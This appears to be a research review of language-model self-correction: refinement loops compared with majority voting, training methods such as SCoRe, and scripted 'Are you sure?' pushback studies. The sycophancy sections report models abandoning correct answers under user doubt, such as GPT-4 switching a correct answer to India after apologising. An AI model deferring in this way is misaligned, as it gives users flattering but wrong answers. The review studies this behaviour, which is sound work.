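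If a wrong draft makes it harder for a model to reach the right answer, several independent attempts should often beat several revisions. Mirzaei tested this with three small Qwen2.5 models, of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on two sets of 150 maths problems. He counted every token each method generated, including its criticisms, and compared it with self-consistency on the same token budget. Across 36 comparisons covering several prompting methods, no method did reliably better than self-consistency, and in ten comparisons the method did reliably worse.

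With the 7-billion-parameter model, three rounds of Self-Refine scored 3.6 points below self-consistency on GSM8K and 6.3 points below on harder problems. Self-Refine hadn't lowered the model's accuracy. In five of the six settings, its final score was identical to that of a single step-by-step answer, but it used roughly five to six times as many tokens. Voting with the extra tokens produced a few more correct answers. The smallest model also showed a flaw in Reflexion, which retries only when the model rates its answer wrong. That model rated every answer correct, so it never retried.

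Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy declined over repeated rounds of refinement but rose steadily with majority voting. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that voting over independent attempts beat successive revisions on AIME 2025. The revision prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to improve its answer based on the problems it had found.

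Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion. With equal token budgets, successive revisions beat independent attempts in 43 of 45 settings. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where a Qwen3 model scored 76.7% with six successive steps and 30.0% with six independent ones. But they limited each step to 4,096 tokens. An independent attempt that reaches the limit has to stop, while a successive step can continue the unfinished work, and the prompt began "Wait, continue your analysis". On long competition problems, that could explain much of the gap. The result therefore supports letting a model think for longer more strongly than it supports reviewing finished answers.

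Refinement can also be combined with voting. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) generated eight solutions to each problem, put each solution through four rounds of criticism and correction, and then took a vote. Averaged over five sets of maths problems, this beat a vote over eight unrefined solutions for all four models tested. The gains ranged from 4.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 12.5 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

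Both methods used eight solutions, but refinement took many more model calls. Each round takes three calls, so refining eight solutions takes 104 in total, against eight for the plain vote. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give voting the same compute budget. They also found that corrections to single solutions did more harm than good for some models in some rounds. Many of these harmful flips did not change the voted answer, because a correct answer can still win when only a few of the eight solutions lose it.

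*CoRefine* (2026) refines more selectively, using signs of the model's confidence to decide when to stop. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on HMMT 2025, it beat a 20-way vote by 11.7 points with almost the same number of tokens. The result is promising but needs repeating, because the gap amounts to three or four problems on a 30-problem contest. Overall, the evidence favours independent attempts over routine review for small models on maths, but whether selective refinement can do better remains an open question.

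### Training models to correct themselves

All of these methods use a model without further training. Kumar and colleagues' SCoRe (2024) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the model to correct itself. The model tries many responses, and the rewarded ones become more likely. In each trial, it answers a question, receives a message that its solution may contain an error, and answers again. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which rebuilt the method for comparison, gave each attempt a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The message is as leading as Huang and colleagues' "find problems", but the model loses reward if it responds by changing a correct answer to a wrong one.

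SCoRe addresses two problems that *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes in training on ready-made examples of corrections. First, the mistakes in the examples differ from the ones the model makes, so SCoRe trains on the model's own answers instead. Second, the model may learn to make only minimal edits, which are safe but repair little.

A later method, *PAG* (2025), trains one model both to solve problems and to verify its solutions. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on a set of competition problems, correcting eight solutions once and then voting on them beat plain voting that used four times as much compute. Mirzaei got a much worse result from prompting a model of the same size. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but they suggest that a small model needs training before its reviews are worth the extra compute.

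This training uses an answer key to assign rewards, which is legitimate because the trained model does not need the key when it reviews answers to new questions. But the need for a key during training limits the method to subjects where researchers have many problems with known answers, and skill at correcting maths may not carry over to other work.

### Building a refinement loop

Someone building a refinement loop should first improve the original prompt so that it states every requirement and gives the model room to reason. Otherwise the second pass will look useful when it is only fixing errors that a better prompt would have prevented. They should then look for an outside check, such as a test suite for code or a short program that verifies a timetable. If the check shows that an answer is wrong but not where the error is, a sensible default is to have the model try again without the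 old draft, because seeing a wrong draft can strongly bias it toward the same answer.

When there is no outside check, the review prompt should make it easy for the model to keep its answer. Zhang's version for maths problems made the previous answer the default and required the model to reply "KEEP" or "CHANGE". The program also has to handle replies that follow neither format. In one run, Qwen2.5-32B produced 664 failed changes on 1,319 problems. Accuracy dropped only from 37.9% to 37.1% because the program fell back on the first answer. Scoring the new replies directly would have given 0%.

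A builder should also compare reviewing every answer with reviewing only low-confidence ones, and compare both with voting that uses the same amount of compute. Open-ended writing, such as email, needs a separate test because voting doesn't suit it and nearly all the evidence here comes from questions with one correct answer or an explicit rule for success.

Any such test should report harmful flips and recoveries separately, along with the number of initially correct and initially wrong answers. It also needs a large sample. Suppose a review turns 4 of 200 correct answers wrong. The measured harm rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. If the model starts at 95% accuracy and the review recovers 40% of its errors, the review breaks even at a harm rate of 2.1%. That rate falls within the interval, so 200 correct answers are too few to tell whether the review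 helps.

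## When a user asks "Are you sure?": scripted pushback experiments

Users who doubt an answer often type little more than "Are you sure?". This is a bare challenge, meaning it gives no reason for the doubt and no alternative answer. It closely resembles Huang and colleagues' review prompt, which also tells the model to look again without adding information about the problem. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately, treating flips after a review prompt as failed self-review and flips after a challenge as sycophancy. But, as in the yogurt example, the same flip could come from deference or from a bad check.

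### The 2023 results

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested ten models on seven classification tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies and answering science questions. After each answer, they sent one of five scripted challenges. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on average. All ten models lost accuracy, with GPT-4 losing 6.4 points and Claude 1.3 losing 35.1.

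The wording of the challenge made a large difference. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. The share of changed answers was 27% with the first wording and 57% with the second. The second wording adds only that the user disagrees, which should have made little difference if the models were simply checking their work, so this is good evidence of deference. Claiming expertise didn't strengthen the effect. Nearly the same objection lowered accuracy by 17.9 points when the user began with "I have a Ph.D. in linguistics from UC Berkeley".

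The models showed some ability to tell good answers from bad, since every one changed its wrong answers more often than its correct ones. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones, but far more of its initial answers were correct.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports a similar test of five assistants, using the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then apologised and switched to India when challenged. Overall, the assistants changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than they changed wrong answers to correct ones. Accuracy fell most for Claude 1.3, by an average of 27% across six question sets.

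The losses were similar among answers that the assistants had rated above 95% confidence, but they rated almost everything highly, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. GPT-4's average stated confidence was 98.9% both before and after the challenge. Lee used a better measure, the probability a model gave to its chosen option, and found that Qwen3-4B still abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers that it had given a probability of at least 90%.

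One question set, AQuA, didn't show the usual drop in accuracy. It contains multi-step maths problems, and the first prompt asked the assistants to choose an option without any working. Their reply to the challenge was therefore their first chance to work the problem out, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the challenge.

### Short answers and long replies

Two studies from late 2026 seem to disagree about whether it helps to challenge a model without suggesting an answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested the effect of a challenge separately from the effect of the user naming an answer. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 trivia questions, 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly. It then received different follow-up messages to those same answers.

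| Second message | Harmful flips | Recoveries | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer again, but change only if sure | 5 | 0 | 57.0% |
| "Again, briefly." | 12 | 4 | 55.5% |
| Bare challenge | 71 | 12 | 30.0% |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 | 21.5% |
| States the correct answer | 10 | 57 | 83.0% |

The bare challenge made 60% of the correct answers wrong and corrected 15% of the wrong ones. At those rates, it lowers accuracy whenever the model starts above about 20%, and this model started at 59.5%. The prompt "Again, briefly." also asked for a second attempt but turned only 12 correct answers wrong, so the expression of doubt caused most of the damage. Tran likens the effect to added randomness, since the challenge unsettled answers without steering them towards the truth.

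Naming an answer in the pushback did steer the models, whether that answer was right or wrong. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, an audit of an existing sycophancy benchmark, where naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched it by 14.1 to 49.5 points. The position of a formatting instruction could also change the results. On the same 36 questions, moving it from the pushback to the original question made Qwen2.5-3B give way 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. Flip rates from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare.

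Lee gave Qwen3-4B 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, and challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the model could write at most 96 tokens in reply, accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. When it could write 1,024, accuracy rose by 5.7 points. With the higher limit, the model corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers, up from 12.3%, but it also changed 13.6% of its correct answers to wrong ones, up from 8.4%. The same increase in the limit took Qwen3-8B from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.8.

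Lee concludes that a challenge can act as useful feedback if the model has room to reason, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Lee took each first answer directly from the probabilities the model gave to the four options, before it had written any reasoning. The long reply was its first chance to reason, just as on AQuA. Lee also didn't run a second pass of the same length without the challenge. The reasoning may therefore account for the entire gain, and the challenge may even have made the gain smaller.

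The two results are compatible. Tran asked for short answers to trivia questions and never tested a prompt that asked for reasoning. A model has little to reason from if it can't recall a trivia fact, but it can often work out the answer to an exam question. The model and the type of question must matter as well as reply length, because even with 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned far fewer correct answers than Qwen2.5-7B did in Tran's test.

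### Replaying the conversation without the challenge

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven frontier models by replaying conversations with and without pushback. (This Huang did not work on the 2023 paper.) Each replay contained a question, the model's answer, one line of pushback and a request to answer again. A matched control removed only the pushback, and the difference between the two flip rates measured its effect. Without a control, some ordinary inconsistency looks like sycophancy. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any pushback.

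In the first test, models judged whether the narrator of each of 240 short moral stories had done something wrong. In some replays the user stated the opposite opinion, and in others the user disputed the answer without giving a verdict. The models' rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. Rankings were similar across different wordings of the same kind, with correlations of 0.82 for opinions and 0.88 for polite disputes. A fairly confident opinion raised GPT-5 mini's flip rate by 38.1 points, but a mild dispute raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the opinion raised it by 2.9 points and the dispute by 15.2.

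A benchmark in which the user states an opinion may therefore be weak evidence of how a model handles "Are you sure?". The result comes from ten of the models and depends partly on the answer format. When the models had to answer yes or no, the correlation rose to between 0.34 and 0.65, depending on how Huang and Zhang treated the question's two phrasings.

The moral stories have no answer key, so a second test used arithmetic. The models had to follow two counters through many rounds of a simple program and say whether one of them ended above a threshold. A mild dispute raised Sonnet 4.6's flip rate by 65 percentage points more for wrong answers than for correct ones. The model showed numerical working in only 15% of its control replies, but in 70% to 91% of its replies to four of the six polite pushback lines. Of the replies with working, 85% to 94% reached the correct answer.

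By contrast, when the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in 98% of the replies that showed no working, and it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. In one replay, it had correctly traced a program through 54 rounds. After the pushback, it said it was recalculating, showed no working, and gave a wrong value. Without the pushback, it kept its correct answer.

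The Sonnet result is better evidence than Lee's that a challenge can itself prompt a useful check, because the control also asked the model to answer again. But both Claude models ran with extended reasoning turned off, so a neutral request to show the working might have helped just as much without casting doubt on the answer.

A single flip rate can't distinguish these two kinds of behaviour. Suppose two models each answer 200 yes/no questions, get 100 right, and change 60 answers when challenged, a flip rate of 30%. The first changes 50 wrong answers and 10 correct ones, so it ends with 140 correct. The second changes 20 wrong answers and 40 correct ones, so it ends with 80.

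Reporting harmful flips and recoveries separately shows which model benefits, but not why an answer changed. In the yogurt example, GPT-3.5 wrote out its working and got the sum wrong, so a harmful flip can follow a real attempt to check. But written working isn't conclusive evidence of checking, because a model may write a justification for an answer it would have given anyway.

### Whose claim the model is checking

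Chat systems label each piece of text as coming from the user, the model, a tool or the system. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether these labels affect how readily a model points out an error. They inserted a false step into the model's own reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and kept only the problems where the model didn't correct it unprompted. In one version, they then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In the others, they also repeated the false step, word for word, as a user message, a tool result or a note from the system's memory.

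Presenting the error as external raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points, with significant gains in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. On maths, Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the error in its own reasoning but flagged it 86.7% of the time when it appeared in a memory note. Repetition wasn't the main reason, since repeating the step inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning added only 6.7 points. Warning Qwen2.5-72B that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered its correction rate from 16.7% to 3.3%.

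Models named the error more often, but their final answers didn't improve significantly. They often recalculated the right answer without mentioning the false step. Each setting had only 30 problems, and the researchers planted the errors, which may differ from a model's own mistakes. Chen and colleagues tested false claims, so their results concern missed errors and don't explain why models change correct answers to wrong ones during a review.

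Still, models don't always defer to users. In a further test on problems the models had solved correctly, they adopted a false step from a user message in their final answer at most 3.3% of the time. When the false step appeared in Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning, the model adopted it 83% of the time. These were intermediate steps that the model could check, and the user wasn't objecting to its answer. Models can evidently rely too much on their own text in one setting and abandon it too easily in another.

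### One cause or several

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy comes from a useful ability to revise answers in light of new information. It occurs when a model gives a user's unsupported claim too much weight. When they attributed the same false claims to different sources, four frontier models followed claims from apparently credible sources far more often than claims from the user. When the source and the user conflicted, the models that changed their answers usually sided with the source.

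The models also followed the user's claim about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the answer. This is evidence against the idea that they agree to please the user. Training on human feedback could still be the cause, since a habit it rewarded could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for a mechanism shared by giving way to users and accepting reliable corrections in two small open models. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported giving way to users, and set them to zero. The models gave way less and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they also became less likely to correct a wrong answer when a reliable source pointed to the right one. When the researchers repeated the search using claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights selected were the same, compared with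 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with fresh examples. This suggests that the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

Lee found that reasoning can separate a model's tendency to abandon correct answers from its tendency to fix wrong ones. He trained a classifier on a model's internal activity to distinguish wrong answers that the model later corrected from those it kept. When replies were short, the classifier also helped predict which correct answers the model would abandon, which suggests a general readiness to switch. With 1,024-token replies, it did not improve on predictions from the model's initial confidence alone. Lee recorded the activity before the reply began, so the difference must come from what happened during the reply.

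Flips under pushback most plausibly involve both deference and failed review. Expressing doubt makes a model more likely to change its answer, and whether the change helps depends on whether the model can check the answer. The doubt implied by a "find problems" prompt may have had a similar effect in Liu and colleagues' tests. But a model can also make a new mistake or miss an old one during review without any pressure. None of these experiments ran a direct test, which would send a neutral review request and a user's challenge after the same answers, allow equally long replies, and compare both with a matched control.

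### Resisting pressure without refusing correction

In Lee's test with long replies, Qwen3-4B changed about 90 correct answers to wrong ones and about 147 wrong answers to correct ones. Training it never to yield would have kept those 90 correct answers but prevented the 147 corrections. In Tran's trivia test, the same policy would have kept 71 correct answers and prevented only 12 corrections. Never yielding can therefore raise or lower accuracy, but a model that never yields will always get the best score on a benchmark that counts only abandoned correct answers.

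Lee made Qwen3-4B less likely to change its answers by directly altering its internal activity while it answered without reasoning. The harm rate fell from 6.1% to zero, but the recovery rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy was unchanged.

Training can have a similar side effect. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep correct answers when a user suggested a wrong one. On a fact-checking set, this made Llama-3.1-8B give way 32.9 points less often, but it also made the model 53.7 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when given a note containing the evidence. But on questions about obscure facts, the same training reduced giving way and slightly improved the use of evidence, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

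Including examples of justified correction in the training helps, but not reliably. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B both to resist unjustified challenges and to accept justified corrections, it improved at both on three of four question sets. Qwen3-8B, which had rarely given in to pushback before the training, did so more often afterward on three of the four. Laban and colleagues tried a similar mixture in 2023, in which the model corrected itself in half of the training conversations. The best version cut Mistral-7B's average accuracy loss under challenge from 9.5 points to 3.8, but the model still lost about 13 points on harder tasks and challenges left out of the training.

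The same pattern appears when the pushback comes from other models. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 open models that several other models agreed on a different answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A published method that asks the model to reflect raised the share of correct MMLU answers it kept by 7.9 points, but lowered the share of corrections it accepted by 15.3 points.

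Reasoning step by step before answering was the only method that helped models both keep correct answers and accept corrections. On MMLU subjects where the models could work out the answer themselves, it raised the share of correct answers they kept by 7.2 points and the share of corrections they accepted by 9.6 points. On hard science questions and factual recall, where their reasoning was less reliable, it raised one share but lowered the other.
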